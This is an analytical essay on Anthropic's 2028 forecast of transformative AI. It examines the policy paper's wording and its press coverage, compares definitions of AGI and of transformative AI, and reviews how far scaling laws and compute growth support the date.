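# Anthropic's forecast of AGI by 2028: what it means and what supports it

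## What the paper says about 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a policy paper about competition between the United States and China. In it, Anthropic mentions in passing that it expects "transformative AI systems" to have arrived by 2028. Several news outlets reported this as a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

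Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a public purpose as well as a profit motive. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The 2028 paper is advocacy aimed at US policymakers. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their present lead depends on advanced chips. It says Chinese companies stay close by smuggling these chips, by using them in data centers abroad, and by "distillation", which means collecting American models'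 answers in bulk to imitate those models. Anthropic wants the US government to close those routes and promote American AI overseas, and thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may then be possible. The company has a commercial interest in these policies because the Chinese companies are its competitors.

### Some basic terms

Claude is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Engineers train it by feeding enormous amounts of text to a very large network of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure corrects the numbers slightly whenever the network's prediction is off, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Further rounds of training reward the model for helpful answers, correct solutions and code that runs. Current models also handle images and can work as agents, issuing a command to a computer, receiving the result, and continuing from there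 until the task is finished or abandoned.

Training a model and running it for users both take large numbers of specialised chips. People in the field call the chips' computing power *compute*. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Researchers compare models using *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as answering science questions or repairing faults in real software, with a set way of marking the answers. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. A high score also does not by itself show that a model can do the job the tasks imitate, because jobs include a lot that nobody has turned into a test.

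AGI is harder to define. Some people use the word for AI at the level of an ordinary educated adult, others for AI that equals the best specialists in every field, and people disagree about whether physical work counts. A forecast date for AGI is therefore of little use unless the forecaster says which definition they mean. "Transformative AI" is usually defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. AI could have those effects while remaining worse than people at many things. A model could also match people on every written test but not have those effects for years, while companies worked out how to use it.

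Anthropic has also used the word "transformative" outside this paper. When it announced a new member of the trust that helps choose its board, Anthropic described its own mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI".

### How firmly Anthropic commits itself

Six passages in the paper relate to when transformative AI will arrive. Understanding them requires knowing the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center," which is Amodei's summary of what he calls powerful AI. He lists six properties of such a system, the first being that it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

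| Place in the paper | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" | 2028 |
| Summary | the country of geniuses "may be close at hand" | none |
| The case for staying ahead | "transformational economic and societal impacts" | "in the coming years" |
| Discussion of the model Mythos Preview | capabilities "will quickly approach" the country of geniuses | none beyond "quickly" |
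| Scenario one | the country of geniuses "has become a reality across critical industries" | 2028, hypothetically |
| End of scenario one | a "transition to transformative AI" seems to be still under way | 2028, hypothetically |

The paper explicitly gives a year for transformative AI only in the introduction, in a subordinate clause of a sentence that announces the two scenarios. Still, "expect" is a fairly strong verb. Someone who expects a thing ordinarily thinks it more likely than not, though the word doesn't indicate how much more likely. Anthropic expects the systems "to have arrived" in the world of 2028, so arrival in 2027 would also fit. The latest date that would fit is less clear, because "2028" could mean any point in the year. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic hopes to avoid a close race with China "two years from now", which points to the middle of 2028, but that phrase concerns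 the race and can't settle a deadline for the technology.

The summary is much weaker. "May be close at hand" is compatible with almost any probability and almost any date a reader would call close. The summary does contain the nearest thing in the paper to a definition: Anthropic describes the country of geniuses as "the level of intelligence we associate with transformative AI". This is still loose, because associating a level of intelligence with transformative AI is not quite the same as equating them, and it leaves open whether that level is enough or whether the transformation must also have begun.

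Anthropic sounds confident again when it discusses Mythos Preview, writing "will" instead of "may", but it makes a weaker claim. It says capabilities "will quickly approach" the country of geniuses, which they could do while staying short of it for years. Anthropic expects the "transformational" impacts "in the coming years" and refers the reader to two essays by Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. *The Adolescence of Technology*, the later of the two, opens with the same urgency but no year: humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (Amodei, 2026).

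The boldest wording is in scenario one, where the country of geniuses is already "a reality" in cybersecurity, finance, healthcare and the life sciences, among other industries. This implies that these industries are already using the models in 2028. Hospitals and banks take time to adopt new systems, so the models would presumably have to exist earlier, perhaps in 2027. But in the same scenario, American companies release new models in 2028 that bring sudden large advances, each comparable in relative impact to Mythos Preview. The scenario closes with the democratic order holding firm "through the transition to transformative AI", which suggests that transformative AI has not yet fully arrived.

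Both statements may be true if arrival means that the first such systems exist, and the transition is the longer process of society adjusting to them. The company's mission, which describes a transition "through" transformative AI, fits that reading, though the words "transition *to*" fit it less well. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic wrote these sentences with a forecast in mind.

A scenario is weak evidence of what a forecaster believes, and Anthropic calls both of these "hypothetical". Scenario two, in which Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, doesn't mention transformative AI or the country of geniuses. The dated forecast rests on one clause in the introduction, which covers both scenarios because it describes 2028, the year in which both are set. Taken literally, the clause means that Anthropic expects transformative AI whichever policy America chooses, and that the choice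 affects who leads when it comes.

### The grounds for the date

Anthropic gives four reasons to think that AI progress is about to accelerate. First, the supply of compute is growing rapidly. Models have become more capable for over a decade as developers used more of it, and Anthropic attributes most of the gains to this alone. Second, scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, imply that further growth will bring further improvement. Third, AI increasingly contributes to AI research and to the training of new models, and Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen. Fourth, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human guidance. Anthropic treats the model as a sign that "an acceleration period" has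 arrived, and cites the number of security bugs that Firefox's developers fixed with its help.

### What the paper leaves out

Anthropic does not show how these grounds lead to 2028 in particular. It gives no calculation that derives a year from the growth of compute or supports 2028 over 2027 or 2031.

The paper also gives no probability and no month. It uses the phrase "high likelihood" once, for Anthropic's view that people will look back on 2026 as America's chance to break away from China. It never uses the term AGI or says that AI will match people across most tasks, which is what readers usually understand by AGI.

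The most important omission is a test of whether the forecast has come true. Anthropic could have named a rate of economic growth, a share of scientific work done by AI, or a set of tasks that the systems must complete. Without such a test, two careful people could disagree in December 2028 about whether the forecast was right. Suppose that AI had by then made a string of major scientific discoveries, but employment and growth looked much as they did in 2025. Someone who defines transformative AI as a level of intelligence might well count that as a success, but someone who defines it as an economic upheaval would not.

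Anthropic describes the expected capabilities more fully in *Policy*, a web page that lists the 2028 paper among the company's proposals. There the company expects AI systems that are "smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields" and able to work on new scientific problems for days or weeks at a time. But the page gives the date as "the next few years" rather than 2028.

The forecast, made in May, also has no conditions attached. In September 2026 Amodei argued in an essay for slowing AI development globally while keeping the limits on chip sales to China, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). After the share sale in November, he promised that Anthropic would pace its own training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not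 to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Either a global slowdown or Anthropic's own pacing could push the date back. It is impossible to tell from the paper whether the forecast already allowed for such delays.

### How "transformative AI" became AGI

The press coverage introduced the word AGI. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, used it in the headline *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. According to the newspaper, Anthropic also predicts that AI may soon do difficult work in research, engineering and cybersecurity "with skill levels similar to trained human professionals". The paper doesn't make that comparison. It does mention a country of geniuses, which the newspaper calls a "nation of geniuses", but that is quite a different standard from trained professionals.

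So the report weakens Anthropic's forecast in some ways and makes it more dramatic in another. "Could" is weaker than Anthropic's "expect", and the level of a trained professional is lower than that of a genius. But the headline is more dramatic than anything in the original because AGI is the more famous term. Financial Express explains AGI as AI with human-like intelligence over a wide range of tasks, which needs no separate training for each, and contrasts it with today's tools "designed for specific jobs". That contrast is out of date, since a single language model of 2026 already writes software, translates and answers medical questions. The open issue is how well and how reliably it does the harder parts of such work.

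A Hindi report by the Indian news outlet ABP Live goes further. Its headline says AI will have human-level understanding by 2028, though the text says only that it may. The text also says AI models will soon surpass human experts in science, engineering and cybersecurity. The report does note that many experts do not expect AGI before 2030.

Other writers stayed closer to the paper's wording. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) keeps the phrase "transformative systems", though it too says only that they "could arrive by 2028". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* omits the forecast and treats the paper as an intervention in American chip policy, published during President Trump's visit to China while Congress was debating export controls. That is a reasonable summary, since little of the paper concerns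 the date.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, keeps the paper's term "transformative AI" but states the forecast more firmly than the paper does. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists "transformative AI arrives in two years" as the first of seven unfounded assumptions behind the paper, and asks why Amodei's earlier date of 2026 or 2027 has become 2028. Amodei gave the earlier date in a January 2025 essay, for AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". "AGI" would have been a fair term for that description, but the 2028 paper doesn't compare AI with people across tasks in this way.

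Whether "AGI by 2028" is a fair summary of the newer forecast depends on what Anthropic means by transformative AI. If it means the country of geniuses, the press has, if anything, understated the claim, since AI that surpassed Nobel Prize winners in most fields would meet most definitions of AGI and exceed several. If it means AI with very large effects on the economy and on the balance of power between states, systems well short of AGI could have those effects, and the press has reported a forecast that Anthropic did not make.

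## The definition behind the forecast

Anthropic calls the country of geniuses a "portrayal of transformative AI", but the details are in two essays by Amodei that the paper cites. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes the good that AI might do if everything went well. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 as a warning to US policymakers and the AI industry, covers the dangers. The second essay repeats Amodei's definition of powerful AI almost word for word, so the standard did not change.

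Only one of the six properties in the definition is a level of intelligence in the ordinary sense. The others concern equipment, persistence, numbers and speed. If Anthropic means only the intelligence, one extremely intelligent model would fulfil the forecast even if it could run in only a dozen copies, far fewer than the word "country" implies. The paper uses the whole phrase, which suggests that Anthropic means all six properties.

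### The six properties

Amodei has in mind a model much like today's language models, or perhaps several models working together. It must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, programming, engineering and writing. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, programming or engineering, so he presumably means the top of each profession. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. Proofs are the easiest to judge, because other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can check them. Work in biology takes longer to judge because it requires experiments, and novelists might never agree on whether a novel is extremely good. Amodei also doesn't list all the relevant fields or explain how many count as "most", so it's unclear whether a system that outdid every living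 mathematician and programmer but wrote dull novels would qualify.

The system must also have the interfaces of a remote worker: text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It should be able to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions. Amodei adds that it does all of this with more skill than "the most capable humans in the world". That is probably the most demanding part of the definition, because it applies to all remote work, not just science. Employers could test it by giving the AI and leading professionals the same remote jobs and having judges compare the results without knowing who produced them.

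It is hard to find the right people to compare an AI with, though. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest giving AI systems and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculating the share of people each system beats. They warn that even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability, and that the highest score in a sample is a statistically unreliable target. Their method could show that an AI outperforms 99 people in 100, but showing that it outperforms everyone would require recruiting the best people alive.

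The system must also be autonomous. It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and work on them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. In the later essay Amodei cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. The definition presumably requires higher reliability, since a smart employee wouldn't fail half of their assignments. It's also unclear whether the length of a task means the time a person would need or the time the AI spends on it. At ten times human speed, a model would finish a 40-hour week of human work in four hours, but if it ran without a break for a week, it would do 1,680 hours of human work, most of a person's working year. The comparison with an employee suggests that Amodei means the time a person would need, which is the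 easier requirement.

The requirement about physical tools is the least demanding. Powerful AI has no body, but it can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and "in theory" it could design new ones for itself. Scientists could test whether an AI meets this requirement by connecting it to an automated laboratory and asking it a question whose answer they had found but not published. Under the definition, AI doesn't have to be able to do nursing, plumbing or building work, except where somebody has already made a suitable robot.

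The resources that trained the model must also be sufficient to run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based the number of copies on how large he expected computing clusters to be by about 2027. Models in 2024 could already work at the required speed, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in perhaps 20. Both numbers are easy to check by timing the model and dividing the available compute by what one copy uses. But the number of copies depends on the owner's supply of chips as well as on the model, so a brilliant model that was too expensive to run in more than a few thousand copies would not meet the definition of a "country of geniuses".

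Finally, the copies must be able to work independently on unrelated tasks or to collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular jobs. Software copies can work independently with almost no extra effort, but collaboration is a substantive requirement. Engineers could test it by giving the same large project to one copy, then to ten, a hundred and a thousand, and measuring how much each increase adds. If a thousand copies mostly repeated one another's work or mistakes, the system would fail this part of the definition, however clever each copy was.

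### How big is the country?

Suppose that a company runs one million copies, each at ten times human speed, which is the low end of Amodei's range. In an hour they do as much thinking as ten million people:

1,000,000 copies × 10 = 10,000,000 people

That leaves out nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so running the copies nonstop multiplies their output by another 4.2. The million copies then do the work of about 42 million full-time employees.

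This is close to the figure in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. But the match seems to be a coincidence, because his 50 million also take ten mental actions for each one of ours. That makes them equivalent to 500 million people before counting nights and weekends, so his country is 50 times the size of the one in the example. He also isn't very careful with the numbers. He justifies the ten-to-one advantage by saying that AI can run hundreds of times faster than people, while his own definition puts the range at 10 to 100.

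The multiplication also measures the amount of thinking, not its results. In the earlier essay, Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days. He lists what would hold it back: the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Adding biologists, for example, doesn't make cells grow faster. He still thinks a larger number of talented researchers could multiply the rate of major biological discoveries by ten or more, because a small number of people make most of them and many could have been made years earlier. A tenfold gain would be enormous, but much smaller than ten million extra scientists might suggest.

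### Why Amodei avoids the term AGI

In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls AGI an imprecise term that has picked up too much science fiction and hype. He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He is also put off by company leaders who talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. Business Insider contrasted his wording with OpenAI's stated aim of building "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

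Amodei's complaint that "AGI" is imprecise is fair, but "powerful AI" is an improvement only because it comes with a list of properties, since "powerful" by itself is vaguer than "general". The new name hasn't caught on even in conversations with him. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Amodei, one chapter title is about AGI being imminent and another is about America and China each having a country of geniuses.

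Amodei's other suggested name, "expert-level science and engineering", reflects his priorities more clearly. It sets a narrower and higher standard than AGI as people usually understand it. His hopes for medicine depend little on whether the system has unrelated skills, such as handling office politics.

### What other people mean by AGI

According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Later definitions differ mainly in which people they compare AI with and what they require it to do.

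OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This commercial standard doesn't obviously exclude physical work, so a country of geniuses without bodies might not meet it, depending on how much of the economy counts as physical. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object to measuring AGI in money in *A Definition of AGI*, because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

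"A Definition of AGI" uses the mind of a well-educated adult as its standard. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of how human mental abilities divide up. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI. The tasks include working out rules from examples, rotating shapes mentally, judging rhythm and remembering a story after a delay. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it.

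Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. They also warn that the total score can mislead, because a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory would have a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, similarly interprets the test as requiring a system to match people across the full range of abilities, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another.

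This definition and Amodei's may differ on memory. He includes learning in what he means by intelligence, but he doesn't list lasting memory as a property. Developers partly make up for models' lack of it by putting huge amounts of text, such as all the code of a project, in front of the model at once. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is inefficient and will not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, Amodei's smart employee needs lasting memory, so his definition implicitly requires it, as theirs does. If they are wrong, and models can manage for weeks with good notes and a large working memory, then a country of geniuses could exist while its AGI score stayed at 90%.

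Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues first published in 2023, replaces the single threshold with a scale. According to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The AI of 2024 was still "Emerging", the level below Competent. Competent AGI, which concerns mental tasks, is the level closest to what most people mean by "AGI", according to a summary of a workshop talk by the AI researcher Oriol Vinyals in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024).

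Powerful AI ranks much higher on this scale. Far fewer than one skilled adult in a hundred could win a Nobel Prize, so Amodei's standard for intelligence is above the Virtuoso threshold in most fields. His standard for remote work is Superhuman, because it requires exceeding the most capable people in the world. A forecast of powerful AI is therefore considerably bolder than a forecast of Competent AGI for the same year.

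But some definitions of AGI are more demanding. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one in which an AI must perform "all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans". Powerful AI only has to be that good in most fields, so it might not qualify. The word "most" also causes a problem in Google DeepMind's scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to assess AI systems, notes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that Morris and colleagues treat a system as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. A similar scale would help with Amodei's definition, under which an AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in only two or three fields doesn't count at all.

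### What other people mean by transformative AI

Anthropic's own term comes from a different tradition, which judges AI by its effect on the world. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a rough and a detailed definition of transformative AI. The rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Open Philanthropy stressed in a later note that it meant an extremely large change, because other people use "transformative" for much less.

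For the detailed definition, AI has to meet at least one of three conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a cost similar to a person's.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

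The condition about jobs concerns only AI's abilities and cost, while the other two depend on its effects. Karnofsky deliberately made the category broad, so AI could qualify by being superhuman in a few areas despite large gaps elsewhere. He names Amodei as one of the three technical advisers he had spoken to most about when such AI might arrive. Karnofsky gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Amodei was therefore familiar with this older usage a decade before Anthropic's paper.

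Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found four existing definitions of transformative AI and thought all of them somewhat ambiguous. They suggest that a technology is transformative if it could cause practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. They distinguish three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would affect most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and would probably raise productivity across the economy. "Radically transformative" AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

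Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "radically transformative" for what Karnofsky calls "transformative". Whether the 2028 forecast is extraordinary depends on which sense of "transformative" it uses. In 2019 they thought that wider use of existing AI could already bring about narrow transformation, through surveillance or autonomous weapons. If they were right, a forecast of narrowly transformative AI by 2028 would hardly need defending, while a new industrial revolution by that year would be the most dramatic economic event in over two centuries.

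The table applies four of the definitions to some imaginary systems. For Karnofsky it uses the rough definition.

| Imaginary system | Powerful AI (Amodei) | AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Competent AGI (*Levels of AGI*) | Transformative AI (Karnofsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals a good professional at every mental task, but only a few hundred copies can run | No | Yes | Yes | No, too few to matter |
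| Beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in millions of copies, but has no lasting memory | Yes, if it can still work for weeks | No | Yes | Yes, if its discoveries change the world enough |
| Does only biology, but so well that it sets off a change like the industrial revolution | No | No | No | Yes |
| Has all six of Amodei's properties and lasting memory, but was finished yesterday and has no users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

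### Arrival and consequences

The last of these imaginary systems shows the main ambiguity in Anthropic's forecast. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which refers to a system's capabilities, from transformative AI, which refers to its effects on humanity. Anthropic took its term from the definitions based on effects but explains it with a list of capabilities. None of Amodei's six properties requires that anyone outside the company use the system or that the economy grow faster.

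Some researchers have tried to bridge the gap by defining transformative AI in terms of its potential effects. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which defines it as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also refer to potential, because nobody can be sure in advance what a technology will do. Under such definitions, the system with no users would count as transformative on its first day, though that may be too early for anyone to know. Karnofsky's condition about scientific work is even harder to check promptly, because it depends on which technologies people eventually credit with the transition.

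Amodei distinguishes between when powerful AI arrives and when it transforms society. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, he says that even if powerful AI is technically only one or two years away, many of its consequences for society may take a few years longer. He can therefore expect AI to be more capable than everyone in one or two years, but to take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he allows still more time for the benefits. He imagines the defeat of most diseases and an escape from poverty for billions of people over the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, which would be between 2033 and 2038 if it arrived in 2028.

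Economic history supports some delay. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, often raise productivity only after people have developed many other inventions to go with them. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI, unlike the Manhattan Project's nuclear explosion, will have no immediate effects and will leave room for doubt about whether it has been achieved. If that is right, the public might not notice the arrival of the country of geniuses, and people who did notice might be unable to prove it. Jeffrey Ding also doubts that the effects would come quickly.

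The paper's timeline is shorter than the one in Amodei's footnote. In scenario one, Anthropic describes "unprecedented economic growth" in 2028 from the adoption of powerful AI at home and abroad. If large consequences take a few years to follow, powerful AI would have to exist by about 2026, though Anthropic may simply have wanted a vivid scenario. Anthropic also makes an explicit exception for military uses, where it expects governments to field a new capability within weeks, not years. That is at least plausible for software that finds vulnerabilities or coordinates drones, since an army needs no clinical trials and can order its units to adopt it. In war or cybersecurity, AI might become what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call narrowly transformative well before it changed ordinary life.

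On balance, the forecast makes more sense as a claim about capability. Anthropic refers to a level of intelligence, and elsewhere in the paper it treats the intelligence of models and their adoption as separate parts of the competition with China. The timing also fits. In January 2026 Amodei saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years and a very strong chance within "the next few", and he attached these estimates to the six properties, not to economic growth. Four months later, someone with those views would write roughly what Anthropic did, that such systems can be expected to have arrived in 2028.

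On this reading, evidence for or against the forecast has to concern what the systems can do, how long they can work alone, and how many copies their owners can afford to run. The economy could be stagnant in December 2028 even if the forecast were correct, and more ordinary AI could cause a boom if it were cheap and widely used.

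## Theory: scaling laws and the growth of compute

Anthropic expects both "the logic of scaling laws" and AI's help in building new models to drive AI toward the country of geniuses. The scaling laws have the longer record. Amodei co-wrote the best-known paper about them in January 2020, while at OpenAI.

### What a scaling law measures

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on different amounts of text. They then measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. Their measure of error, the *loss*, depends on the probability the model gave to the token, or piece of text, that actually came next. It is the natural logarithm of that probability, without its minus sign, averaged over many tokens. A model that typically gives the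 right token a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3.

Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, provided that the model was the right size and had enough text to learn from:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the compute, and C₀ is a constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their results. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. The example model's loss would fall from 2.3 to 2.05, and it would typically give the right token a 13% chance instead of 10%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

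The pattern held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it must eventually break down, because language is partly unpredictable and loss therefore can't fall to zero. Two of their equations contradicted each other at roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly to reach the predicted loss. The largest known training run has since used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, which is far past that point.

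In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls the size of the corrections made to the network during training. It should shrink at a pace that suits the length of the training run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their finding by building Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the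 parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

Their formula also includes a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. More compute can shrink the other two terms but not E, which represents the unpredictability of language itself. The exact numbers are less certain than the general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questions the fitted values and their confidence intervals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems, because the slope can change with experimental conditions.

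### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

These formulas describe only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel objected that nobody had published a scaling law for this later stage. Amodei replied that Anthropic sees the same pattern there as in the earlier stage, and that on many kinds of task the score rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor.

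A law had in fact been published by then, and its shape is less encouraging. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) found that an S-curve fitted their results better than a power law. With more compute, the share of tasks that a model solves rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens below a ceiling. They measured this on 1,000 problems kept out of training but of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve doesn't show how well the skills carry over to other work.

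The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line, so Amodei may be describing the middle of the same curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two shapes and finds that both fit existing results almost perfectly. But when the researchers used the early part of a run to predict the rest, the predictions were highly reliable only up to about twice the compute, and only in mathematics and on average scores. Coding and planning were noisier. At the recent growth rate, total training compute doubles about every five months, while Anthropic was forecasting more than two years ahead.

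Developers can also spend compute while a model is answering, by letting it reason at length or try several solutions. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024, did better on contest mathematics the longer they reasoned, again with diminishing returns. This helps with the intelligence part of Amodei's definition but makes the part about the number of geniuses harder to meet. If a model needs a hundred times the computation to answer like a genius, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many geniuses. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 include an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times.

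### From a curve to a date

Getting from a scaling law to the year 2028 takes four steps, and the support for them gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Compute grows at a certain rate | Measured up to 2026, projected after that |
| Prediction error falls as compute grows | Measured over a huge range, extrapolated beyond the largest models |
| Lower error brings new abilities | Measured for some tasks, irregular for many others |
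| Those abilities meet the definition of powerful AI | Assumed |

Kaplan and colleagues did not settle how a model's error relates to its abilities. They compared the problem to economic growth, where a smooth total does not show which inventions produced it. Five years later, Lourie and colleagues (2025) reviewed results from earlier studies in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that performance on a given task usually did not follow a predictable curve. Some abilities appeared suddenly, some got worse before they got better, and some showed no trend. As few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, according to the summary in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of measuring might remove some of this unpredictability.

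*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that loss tracks ability closely, even across different model designs, as long as every model learns from the same text. This is reassuring about the theory but doesn't help much with forecasting, because developers often change their training data, and have good reason to.

No measurements support the last step, from a model's loss to what it can do. Nobody knows how low the loss would have to be for a "country of geniuses", and the scaling curve doesn't show it. Even if we knew exactly how much compute a company would have in December 2028 and what loss it could reach with it, we still couldn't tell whether the resulting model could run a laboratory for a week.

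*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, separates two disputes that people often confuse: whether scaling will continue to bring gains, and whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. Optimists and pessimists both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the improvement extends to problems unlike anything in training. The most pessimistic view is that current designs can neither reach general intelligence nor invent the designs that would. In that case, Anthropic's feedback loop could not produce AGI by 2028 either.

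### Can compute keep growing until 2028?

The 2028 paper contains several figures about chips, but they compare who has more computing power, so they don't show how fast the total is growing. Anthropic cites one estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and another that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. These ratios could be the same whether total compute tripled or didn't grow at all.

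Epoch AI, the best public source on total training compute, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months isn't worthwhile, presumably because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Frontier models will reach that limit in about 2027. If nothing makes up for the lost growth in run length, compute will then grow about 3.6-fold a year.

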